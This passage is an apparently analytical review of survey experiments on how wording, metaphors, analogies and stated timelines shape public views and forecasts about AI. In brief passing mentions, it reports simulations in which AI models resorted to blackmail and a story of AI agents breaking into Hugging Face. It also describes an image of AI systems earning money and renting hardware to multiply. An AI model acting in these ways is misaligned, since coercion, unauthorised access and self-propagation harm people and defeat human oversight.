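Experiments can separate these explanations, and Cheng and colleagues cite some that tested metaphors for crime. People who read that crime was a virus infecting a city supported rehabilitation more, and punishment less, than people who read that it was a beast preying on the city. Metaphors for AI could have similar effects, but people may already have firmer ideas about chatbots than about crime policy in an unfamiliar city.

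### Eight pages with and without humanlike verbs

An experiment from June 2026 tested humanlike language directly. Researchers recruited 815 Americans online, none with a background in computer science. Each participant read one of four packets, which contained three articles and ran seven or eight pages. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or products.

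For each technology, the researchers edited real articles into a humanlike version and a plain one. The versions differ in their verbs (a model "thinks about" or "processes" a problem) and in who acts (AI creates content, or people use AI to produce it). The researchers kept the facts the same as far as possible, which makes this close to equivalence framing, although "thinks" arguably implies more than "processes".

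A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers included this group to check whether one session of reading could change anyone's views at all. After each article, participants in all groups answered three questions about its content, and the researchers used the scores to exclude careless readers.

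Everyone answered survey questions before and after reading. The effect of humanlike wording is the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, humanlike version) − (after − before, plain version).

Some of the questions changed between the two rounds. Before reading, for example, people said whether humans might rely too much on AI, and afterwards they said whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Average agreement with the statements about loss of control fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were more extreme. Comparing the groups is still fair because they all received the same questions.

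The researchers reported Bayes factors instead of confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals below are approximations calculated from their published changes, *p*-values and Bayes factors. All three outcomes use five-point scales, and the wording effects are averages over the two technologies.

| Outcome | Effect of humanlike wording | Change after the Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on society | +0.03 (−0.06 to +0.12) | −0.40 (−0.55 to −0.25) |
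| Testing can make AI safe | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | −0.32 (−0.51 to −0.13) |
| Humans may lose control of AI | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | −0.14 (−0.30 to +0.02) |

Humanlike wording made almost no difference to these views. The intervals exclude effects much larger than 0.14 points, about a third of the Doomsday packet's effect on opinions of AI's impact on society.

The figures in the last column show only how the Doomsday readers' own answers changed. The other four groups can serve as a control. Their opinion of AI's impact on society rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points, so the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point lower relative to them. The comparison also changes the result for loss of control, where agreement fell by only 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers but by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The warnings therefore probably made people more worried about losing control than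 they would otherwise have been, although the researchers classed the change within the Doomsday group as inconclusive.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = *P*(data | there is an effect) / *P*(data | there is no effect).

The factor was about 147,000 in favour of the Doomsday packet changing views of AI's impact on society. For humanlike wording, the factor was about 4 to 9 in favour of "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The outcomes also included who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace human workers.

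These factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that effects would typically be around half a point on five-point scales, which is larger than the Doomsday packet's effect on any of the three outcomes in the table. When they halved the expected size, the evidence that humanlike descriptions of language models had no effect on opinions of AI's impact weakened from a factor of 6.6 to 3.4. An effect of 0.1 points would be hard to distinguish from no effect by this method, so the result is fairly strong evidence against large effects but weak evidence against very small ones.

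Before and after reading, participants wrote descriptions of a picture showing a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who read the humanlike packet about language models did not increase their use of humanlike phrases more than those who read the plain one.

### The questions that came close to a forecast

Participants in the experiment answered four questions about the world in 10 to 20 years, but were not asked when advanced AI would arrive. Two questions were about whether people would still want human doctors and teachers. The other two were about whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment, and at least as good as human teachers at managing children's education. The questions about ability resemble fixed-years questions, except that participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" instead of giving a probability.

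Of the people who read the humanlike packet about language models, 39% expected AI to match doctors both before and after reading. Among those who read the plain version, the share fell from 40% to 35%. These figures exclude people who were unsure. The five-point difference between the two groups' changes could easily be due to chance (*p* = .318). Its 95% interval runs very roughly from −5 to +15 points, so the humanlike wording could have had a considerable effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

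The result for teachers was closer to the usual .05 threshold. The share who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% after the humanlike packet and fell by one percentage point after the plain one (*p* = .052). But the researchers compared 13 outcomes for each of two technologies, and chance alone would probably put one or two of those 26 comparisons below .05. For recommendation systems, humanlike wording made no difference to answers about teachers, and expectations about doctors fell slightly more after the humanlike version than after the plain one.

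The Doomsday packet also had no clear effect on these expectations, even though it made people think worse of AI. The share who expected AI to match doctors fell by 4 points, and the share who expected it to match teachers rose by 4. The share who thought AI would replace human experts, with no date specified, rose by 9 points, but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With fewer than 100 people in the group, the study could have missed large effects on forecasts. Still, the contrast fits the idea that a text can change how people feel about AI without changing what they think it will be able to do.

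### Metaphors designed to explain bias

In the crime studies, the metaphor was meant to change what people wanted done. Campaigners may also want a metaphor to help people understand how a technology works. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the American non-profit's search for language that would help the public understand bias in AI. It reports 8,255 participants, although the figures for the separate stages add up to 8,253.

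The institute began with interviews in December 2022, in which its researchers showed 50 people seven metaphors. These compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. Each came with an explanation. For example, an amplifier makes sound louder but can distort it, and AI can likewise magnify the biases in its data.

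A pilot survey of 250 people then tested five definitions of AI, all of which described it as finding patterns or making connections in large amounts of data. Participants rated nine statements, such as "AI can think and reason just like humans can", then read one definition and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions were a plain one and one that added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. Both made people less likely to see AI as a conscious being. However, the survey had no control group, so the definitions may not have caused all of the change.

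The next stages were group discussions and survey experiments. In August 2023, 36 people discussed definitions, values and examples of biased AI in six online groups. Such sessions can show whether people pick up a phrase and use it correctly with others, but they can't measure its effect, because participants influence one another and there is no comparison group. To measure effects, the institute ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults in total. It randomly assigned participants either to read one of several short messages for at least 30 seconds or to join a control group that went straight to the questions.

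The surveys tested four metaphors, in which AI "amplifies" bias, "echoes" it, "mines" data, or tears data into shreds and tapes them back together. The other messages had no central metaphor and covered topics such as fairness, corporate power and the people who build AI.

The metaphor with the clearest result was "echo". Among people who read that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group. Among those who read only that AI echoes society's biases, agreement was 1.75% higher, which was not statistically significant. Both messages used the same metaphor, so the claim about power probably explains most of the larger increase.

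"Amplify" had smaller effects. Agreement that AI is unbiased was about 4% lower than in the control group, and agreement that biased AI causes harm was about 3.6% higher. Only one of these two results was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Messages that described the people who design, test and use AI, without any metaphor, reduced the belief that AI does not need humans by 4.4% in one version and 6.2% in another.

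The control group read nothing, so it is hard to attribute any effect to the metaphors. The "amplify" message also explained that biased data lead to biased results, which people could have learned without hearing about amplification. A better control group would have read the same text with "amplify" replaced by "increase".

Some of the results may also be due to chance. The institute tested 32 messages against control groups, with five sets of questions. Of these roughly 160 comparisons, about eight would be expected to pass the 5% threshold even if no message had any effect. The document's charts include only results that support the institute's recommendations, and "shred" and "mining" do not appear in them. The effects may be real, but they could easily be smaller than they appear in the charts.

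None of the questions were about when AI would reach any level of ability. One statement, "AI can do everything that humans can do", was about the present. Defining AI as mere pattern-finding might lead people to expect human-level AI later, or they might decide that a machine only needs to find patterns to do most jobs. The institute's data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Machine-like words and trust

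Humanlike language does not necessarily make people trust AI more. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that machine-like language worked better in a news article. In August 2025, 862 Germans read about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risks, and in each case it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

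The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale, relative to people who read the risk article with no such description. The figures are for a person with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Article | No description | Humanlike | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Stresses progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

In the risk article, machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.74). Humanlike wording raised it by 0.28 points (0.03 to 0.54), but this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the progress article, neither wording raised trust. The researchers had expected both wordings to raise trust most alongside good news. They suggest that readers of the risk article needed reassurance, while readers of the progress article already had it.

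The table shows that the effect of machine-like wording did not add to that of progress framing, although the abstract's phrase "further improved trust" could suggest that it did. With the two articles weighted equally, machine-like wording raised trust by an average of about a quarter of a point, and humanlike wording by less than a tenth of a point.

In a second experiment, 868 Germans chatted with an AI system about brain–computer interfaces. Half used "Kai", which had a human face and a friendly style, and half used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a concise style. People felt more personally connected to Kai than to InfoBot, by 0.54 points (interval 0.34 to 0.74), but they did not trust Kai more (difference −0.15 points, interval −0.37 to +0.07). Because the name, picture and style all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them created the feeling of connection.

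The results call for some caution because many participants may have answered carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. If many answers were careless, the true effects on attentive readers may be larger than the reported ones. The effects are also on trust in AI as a source of information, and someone can trust a chatbot's medical answers while still thinking that human-level AI is a century away.

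### Weak words or too small a dose?

The results may be weak because readers look past single words to what a text says. Or the words may matter, but one short reading is not enough to change anyone's mind.

The Doomsday packet counts against the second explanation in its simplest form. It was about as long as the other packets, and people read it in a single session, yet it clearly changed their views. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because every page of the Doomsday packet was about danger, while the humanlike and plain packets differed only in verbs and phrases scattered through otherwise identical text. Eight pages therefore gave people a much smaller dose of humanlike language than of warnings.

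The German article is better evidence on this point. It was short and only partly about the chatbot, but machine-like wording still raised trust by almost half a point in the risk version, which is not a small effect. The difference lies in the kind of word used. Calling a chatbot precise and objective gives readers a reason to trust it, while writing that a model "crafts" text instead of "producing" it gives them no reason to think better or worse of AI. The two "echo" messages fit this pattern, since the version with an extra claim about power had the larger effect.

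The first explanation seems right for a single text if amended to say that words can change answers when they make a claim that bears on the question, but do little when they only change the style. This conclusion comes from comparing studies with different outcomes and populations, and no single experiment has tested it.

The reading experiment doesn't show what years of exposure to humanlike language might do. In it, 89% of participants had already used chatbots, and most people have seen headlines about what AI "thinks" or "wants". Reading eight more pages, with or without such language, would do little to change the effect of that exposure. The experiment could therefore have found no effect even if humanlike language has a large one over time. The rise in humanlike metaphors between 2023 and 2024 could reflect such a slow effect, or people may simply have been describing the chatbots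 they had begun to use.

To measure a slow effect, researchers would have to control what people read for months. They could give volunteers a browser extension that rewrites humanlike phrases in news about AI, and give a control group one that makes only trivial changes. If they asked both groups every month for the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years, they would also learn whether the language affects forecasts. Volunteers would still hear colleagues and television presenters say that a chatbot "thinks", so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

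## Do comparisons with other dangers and past upheavals change forecasts or concern?

No published experiment seems to have shown randomly chosen people a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution or an alien civilisation, and then asked them when they expect human-level AI to arrive. This is the largest gap in the evidence on framing and AI timelines, because writers use these comparisons all the time. The closest studies measured support for AI, fear of unemployment, or agreement with a statement ranking AI with nuclear war.

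The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate, including an alien, a nuclear weapon, a successor to humanity and a fourth industrial revolution. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected suggest that ordinary Americans seldom think of such comparisons unprompted. Most people probably come across the grander ones while reading, so a survey experiment could imitate this fairly well.

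### What the comparisons suggest about speed, danger and control

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons spread soon after ChatGPT's release. *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) reports that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons and that the United Nations Secretary-General proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. People who hear the comparison may infer that AI could kill millions, that it will arrive within years of a breakthrough, and that governments can control it by guarding rare materials.

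*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The analogy is weakest on control. Inspectors can track uranium, but AI is software, and private companies lead its development. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, which gave countries a shared view of the nuclear danger. Some researchers want governments to control advanced computer chips as they control uranium. However, chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a leaked AI model can spread in a way that has no nuclear parallel.

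The speed inferred from the nuclear comparison depends on the starting point. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to 1938, the comparison points to 2029. If the decisive discovery has yet to happen, the comparison gives no date. Hatz notes that early studies mostly covered the 1940s, while recent ones often cover later treaties and inspections. Readers of the early studies might picture a technology that is about to arrive, while readers of the recent ones might picture one that is already here.

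Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. This is convincing for researchers who study the history in detail, but a survey respondent who reads one sentence about the bomb learns about the similarity and not the differences.

The Industrial Revolution suggests a slower change, and one that humanity survives. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) gives a later example of economic upheaval. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, so the share halved roughly every 23 years. But these figures measure how long an economy took to reorganise, while the HLMI question is about when the technology will be feasible. A reader could reasonably push back their forecast for mass automation by 30 years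 without changing their date for human-level AI. The comparison is doubtful even for adoption, because every farm needed its own tractor, while software can reach people through phones they already own.

Writers also draw opposite lessons from this history. Some critics of capitalism say that British workers waited more than half a century to benefit from industrialisation. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) rejects that claim. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* bases a forecast about today's opponents of AI on the Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s. If a survey mentioned the Industrial Revolution without specifying a lesson, some respondents might become calmer and others more worried, and the average might not change.

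The alien comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists. As Chace recounts in *Stephen Hawking joins the debate*, they imagined a superior civilisation texting that it will arrive in a few decades, and asked whether humans would simply tell it to call on arrival. The story suggests powerful beings with their own purposes, whom nobody on Earth can switch off, but it also includes a timeframe. If people gave different forecasts after reading it, a researcher could not tell whether the aliens or the words "a few decades" had caused the change. The story is also misleading about control, because people build AI and can delay it, while the aliens are already on their way.

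Comparing AI to a new species suggests that it will multiply. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends a related image, in which AI systems earn money, rent more hardware and soon form a "population" of billions. The biological comparison may mislead people about how fast AI could multiply, because evolution takes many thousands of years to produce a species and animals take months or years to raise their young, but a computer can copy a program in minutes.

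Comparisons can also define what a survey is asking about. In the survey reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 73% of researchers who work on language software agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A much smaller share agreed with a statement about a catastrophe on the level of all-out nuclear war, and some respondents objected that this was far too strong and said they would have accepted a milder phrasing. The gap between the two questions is not evidence either way on whether such comparisons persuade people, because here the comparison sets the size of the event and so ought to change the answers.

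### How to test the effect on dates

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. One group would read a short neutral text about AI. A second would read the same text with a comparison to the atomic bomb and its seven years of development, and a third with a comparison to the Industrial Revolution and its many decades. A fourth group would read that important technologies can take seven years, and a fifth that they can take many decades, with no historical comparison. Everyone would then estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years and rate their concern. The last two groups' answers would show how much of any effect came from the stated speed alone.

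In the American survey of 2018, the middle half of the answers for the ten-year date ran from 30% to 70%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift requires

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 30 / 5)² ≈ 560

people in each group, or about 2,800 for all five. Smaller shifts would need many more, and they are quite possible. In the experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, as Institute for Law & AI points out, most readers of the "virus" version still favoured law-and-order policies, though by a smaller majority than readers of the "beast" version.

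One experiment gave people evidence about automation instead of an analogy. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019, all employed or looking for work. A randomly chosen group read that digital technologies create jobs as well as replacing them, and that a study of several countries had found no net job losses from robots. Their concern about rising unemployment was 0.15 standard deviations lower than in a control group that read neither claim. Telling another group that robots reduce the share of low-skilled workers in employment had little effect, probably because around 90% of people already expected low-skilled workers to fare differently from others.

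Comparisons with past upheavals often carry the same reassuring message about jobs, so they might also reduce concern a little. But the people in this experiment read a research finding about modern robots, which is a better reason for calm than a precedent from the steam age. They also did not say when they expected AI to do most human work.

### Pandora's box, social progress and the Terminator

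Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a "Pandora's box" frame, named after the Greek myth of a container of evils that can't be put back once released. The 1,936 American adults took part between 17 and 27 March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". The experiment then randomly assigned them to read one of two further texts, both, or neither. The "social progress" text said that some people expect AI to make life safer and better. The "Pandora's box" text said that some people think AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

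Respondents rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research, and for banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scale for the ban so that a high number always meant a favourable view of AI, then averaged the three answers. The intervals in the table are approximate and do not account for the survey weights.

| Text | Respondents | Average support, from 0 to 4 | Difference from no text (95% interval) |
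|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 | |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 | +0.09 (−0.03 to +0.21) |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 | −0.09 (−0.21 to +0.03) |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) |

Only the gap of 0.18 points between "social progress" and "Pandora's box" was statistically significant. Neither text clearly differed from no text at all, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning reduced support or that the promise raised it, only that they had different effects. (The paper also gives an overall average of 2.65. This cannot be right for the same data, since all four groups scored lower, but it may come from answers before weighting.)

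The paper reports no separate results for development, funding and a ban, so the average could hide shifts in opposite directions. Someone who reads that AI could end humanity may oppose its development but still want the government to pay for research, if only to learn how to make it safe. We also cannot tell whether the warning made anyone more willing to ban AI.

The experiment is also a weaker test of analogy than its name suggests, because "Pandora's box" was the researchers' label and respondents read a plain list of dangers with no mention of the myth. The myth would have added the idea that opening the box is irreversible, which might have affected respondents differently.

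The images came closer to a comparison. Chance also decided whether each person saw no image, the Amazon and Apple voice assistants, two friendly robots, or hostile machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. On average the images made no significant difference to support (*p* = .25). But there was a significant interaction (*p* = .01), which means that the effect of a text depended on the image beside it. For two texts and two images, an interaction is a difference between differences:

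interaction = (progress − Pandora, with image A) − (progress − Pandora, with image B).

Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about social progress and saw images of voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read a warning and saw images of film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture of a robot can mean many things on its own, and that a text with the same message makes its meaning clear.

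That explanation is plausible, but the gap of almost half a point exaggerates the effect. The study had 16 combinations of text and image, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither had any effect, the highest and lowest of the 16 averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The interaction itself is harder to dismiss because the significance test takes all the combinations into account, though the researchers call it small.

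In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings by heads of AI companies and did not convince conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Participants were then more willing to believe in catastrophic risks, and they mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the second script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, which may have prompted these references. Engagious also changed other arguments between the rounds and did not use random assignment, so it can't tell which change made the difference. Still, the sessions suggest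 that people may respond differently to a film comparison once they have heard of a real incident that resembles the plot.

### The statement that ranks AI with nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics ...". Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In early June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with the statement and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. It also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, with the two questions in random order. Support was similar to agreement, at 58%, but only 22% were opposed and 18% were neutral. Some people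 apparently disagreed with the statement but didn't mind if others acted on it.

Agreement ranged from about 40% to 96% in other surveys with the same wording, so the comparison with nuclear war doesn't bring different audiences to the same view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed. Among 89 people at the event, held at Harvard University, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards, but people who attend an event about AI risk aren't typical. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), around 40% of students agreed. A similar share, though not necessarily the same students, expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years.

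Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several. The sample was not weighted to match the population.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
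| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| Such fears are science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people objected to the comparison directly. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others called it unfair or extreme. Climate change came up often, although the statement doesn't mention it. Several people thought other threats were closer, and 7.9% said both that there were other priorities and that AI was not a threat yet.

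The "not yet" answers are the closest this study comes to AI timelines. One person put the danger "years, decades, if not a century off", and another noted that Siri could not even take down a text message reliably. These people seem to have little concern because they expect the danger to come late, though the survey had no question about dates. A late date is a weak reason to do nothing if the preparations would take decades.

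People's explanations can't show that the comparison with nuclear war made them disagree with the statement, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and come up with a sensible reason when asked. The statement supplied such a reason by naming two other dangers. Someone who dislikes alarming talk about technology might disagree with any version of the statement, and mention nuclear war only because the words are on the screen. Some people may also have several reasons for disagreeing, so that removing one would not change their answer.

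They may reject the ranking itself. In the 2018 American survey by the research centre GovAI, respondents on average put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 60% for terrorist attacks and 68% for cyber attacks. They also expected the harm from AI to be less severe. Rethink Priorities found that people in Britain, too, worried much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. Someone with these views can disagree with the statement and still want strict rules for AI without contradiction.

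A further problem is that the researchers analysed only the explanations of people who disagreed. The comparison may have put off some readers and convinced others that the danger is large. If it put off 5% of the population and won over 10%, the explanations of those who disagreed would look the same as they do now.

Rethink Priorities suggests testing whether messages that mention extinction or other priorities work better or worse than messages that don't. To test the statement, researchers could show a third of respondents the original, a third only the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a third a version that adds climate change to the list. Each group would need about 1,500 people to reliably detect a five-point difference in agreement. But agreement alone would be a poor measure, because the shorter statement claims less and is easier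 to accept. All respondents should also answer the same questions about how worried they are, which policies they support and when they expect HLMI. If the comparison only annoys people, agreement with the statement will fall while their worry stays the same. The researchers should also ask respondents to explain their answers, and count how many people who read the short version mention nuclear war unprompted.

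## Do people change their forecasts when told that AI is coming soon?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that AI would take many jobs within about two years, and told others that this was decades away. The stated date had little effect on people's own forecasts or on how worried they were. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), their article in *The Journal of Politics*, appears to report the only published experiment that varied the stated date of powerful AI and then asked people for a date of their own.

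### One warning with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group, which received no timeline, or to one of three texts that placed job loss from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press account from Menon's university, UC Merced, each text described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. "Transformative AI" is therefore a less demanding standard here than HLMI, which covers every task.

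After reading, respondents estimated when their own jobs and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn), limits on automation, job retraining and more funding for AI research.

### What changed and what did not

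Reading that AI would take jobs apparently made people somewhat more worried about job loss, but a nearer date did not generally increase that worry. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. Of the three texts, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, UC Merced reports.

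Support for the policies did not change, even with the three groups combined. Zhang had reached a similar conclusion in *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* (2022).

The result for expected dates is less clear. UC Merced reports that the texts "did not meaningfully alter" views on when job losses would occur, but also that people who read about the rapid development of generative AI expected automation "somewhat sooner". These statements can both be true if the shift was small, which is consistent with Menon and Zhang's comment in the same article that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations". Without a figure in years, we can't tell the size of the shift.

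The press account is less accurate than the abstract in other ways too. It says shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but Menon and Zhang write in the abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase such concerns, and the press account itself agrees with this further down. Its headline says people don't worry about losing their jobs to AI, but the experiment measured differences in worry between groups, which could be zero even if everyone were very worried. It also lists "Genesis" alongside Claude and ChatGPT, presumably meaning Google's Gemini.

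### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

If the four groups were of equal size, each had 610 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups, in standard deviations of the answers, is then

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057.

With groups of 610, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is 2.8 times the standard error. Survey weights would make the smallest detectable effect somewhat larger. Arntz and colleagues found that a reassuring text about robots and jobs reduced concern by 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with groups of 610 would detect an effect of that size only about three times in four.

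For a policy that half of the respondents support, 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points. This experiment would probably have missed a text that raised support for a basic income from 50% to 54%, which would be a major success for a campaigner. The policy results are therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones.

Combining the three texts makes small effects slightly easier to detect. A comparison of 1,830 readers with 610 controls can detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. If each text raised concern by 0.12 standard deviations, whatever its date, each would have a 55% chance of reaching significance on its own, and the combined comparison would have a 73% chance. It would therefore be ordinary to find a significant effect for one text and for the combined comparison, but not for the other two texts, even if the date made no difference.

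This matters for the result about 2060. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* turns it into a claim that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 text. That does not follow. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.20 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.08 (these numbers are invented). Then

2060 against control: 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5, which is significant.

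2026 against control: 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, which is not.

2060 against 2026: (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.08 = 1.25, which is not.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. The control group drops out of the last line because both effects are measured from it, leaving a comparison of two groups of the same size as before. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from −0.06 to +0.26, so the 2026 text might even have worried people more than the other text. A researcher has to compare the two groups directly to claim that one date worries people more than another.

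The result for 2060 could also be a false positive. With three texts and one outcome, the chance that at least one text passes the 5% threshold by luck is up to 14%. Menon and Zhang had expected shorter timelines to have the larger effect, so they did not predict this result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it.

### Why a nearer date should worry people more

Menon and Zhang based their predictions on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people picture distant events in general terms and near events in concrete detail. A reader of the 2060 text might therefore think about "the future of work", while a reader of the 2026 text might think about next year's rent. The nearer date should then cause more worry and more demand for government help.

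Self-interest leads to the same prediction. A 50-year-old in 2024 will be 86 in 2060, and presumably retired. A text that puts the job losses in 2060 should therefore reassure them, at least about their own income.

The results do not support the prediction, but they do not refute the theory either. A date can make an event feel near only if the reader believes it. The theory does not predict that someone who reads "2026" but still expects 2050 will worry more. If the texts hardly changed the dates readers expected, the experiment did not create the sense of nearness whose effects it was meant to measure.

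Even if the texts did change people's forecasts, the effect on support for a policy could be tiny, because the change in forecasts would first have to change how worried people are. Suppose a text shifts the expected date by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of that shift raises worry by 0.3, and each standard deviation of worry raises support for a policy by 0.3. Worry would then rise by 0.09 standard deviations and support by 0.027. Detecting the effect on support would require more than 21,000 people in each group.

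Nearness may also matter less for policy than the theory suggests, because people can have firm views about a technology they expect later. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) surveyed Americans, whose median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for sentient AI. Yet support for a ban was slightly higher for sentient AI (69%) than for AI smarter than humans (63%), though the comparison is loose because the two technologies raise different moral questions.

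Another possible reason is that people care more about other issues. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, Free Systems argues that Americans feel negative about AI but do not rank it among their 20 most important issues, although it was the fastest-rising issue in January. Someone who worries slightly more about automation after reading a short text may still care far more about food prices and see no reason to change their mind about a basic income.

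### Was 2060 simply easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 text raised worry because its forecast seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is possible, and it fits construal level theory, which treats unlikely events as psychologically distant too. An absurdly early date may therefore make AI seem closer in time but also less likely. If readers think the 2026 forecast has a 10% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast has a 40% chance, the nearer event would have to feel four times as bad to cause the same worry.

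But the researchers acknowledge that they did not test credibility, and surveys give conflicting evidence about which dates Americans would find credible. If the median American expected artificial general intelligence within two years, the 2026 text roughly matched what people already believed, and 2060 should have sounded far too late. Americans had also given early dates in the 2018 survey. Neither result suggests that Americans would have found 2026 outlandish.

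People may expect the technology soon and the job losses much later. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. That is a high chance of a personal disaster, but the average worker still thinks they will probably keep their job. A text that predicts widespread job loss within two years would contradict this expectation, unlike a text about 2060.

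According to ScienceBlog, the question about worry concerned job loss within the next decade. A reader who believed the 2060 text should have concluded that the next decade was fairly safe. If worry rose anyway, readers were probably reacting to the idea of AI taking jobs rather than the date. This explanation would also fit the combined result, and it does not require the 2060 forecast to be especially believable.

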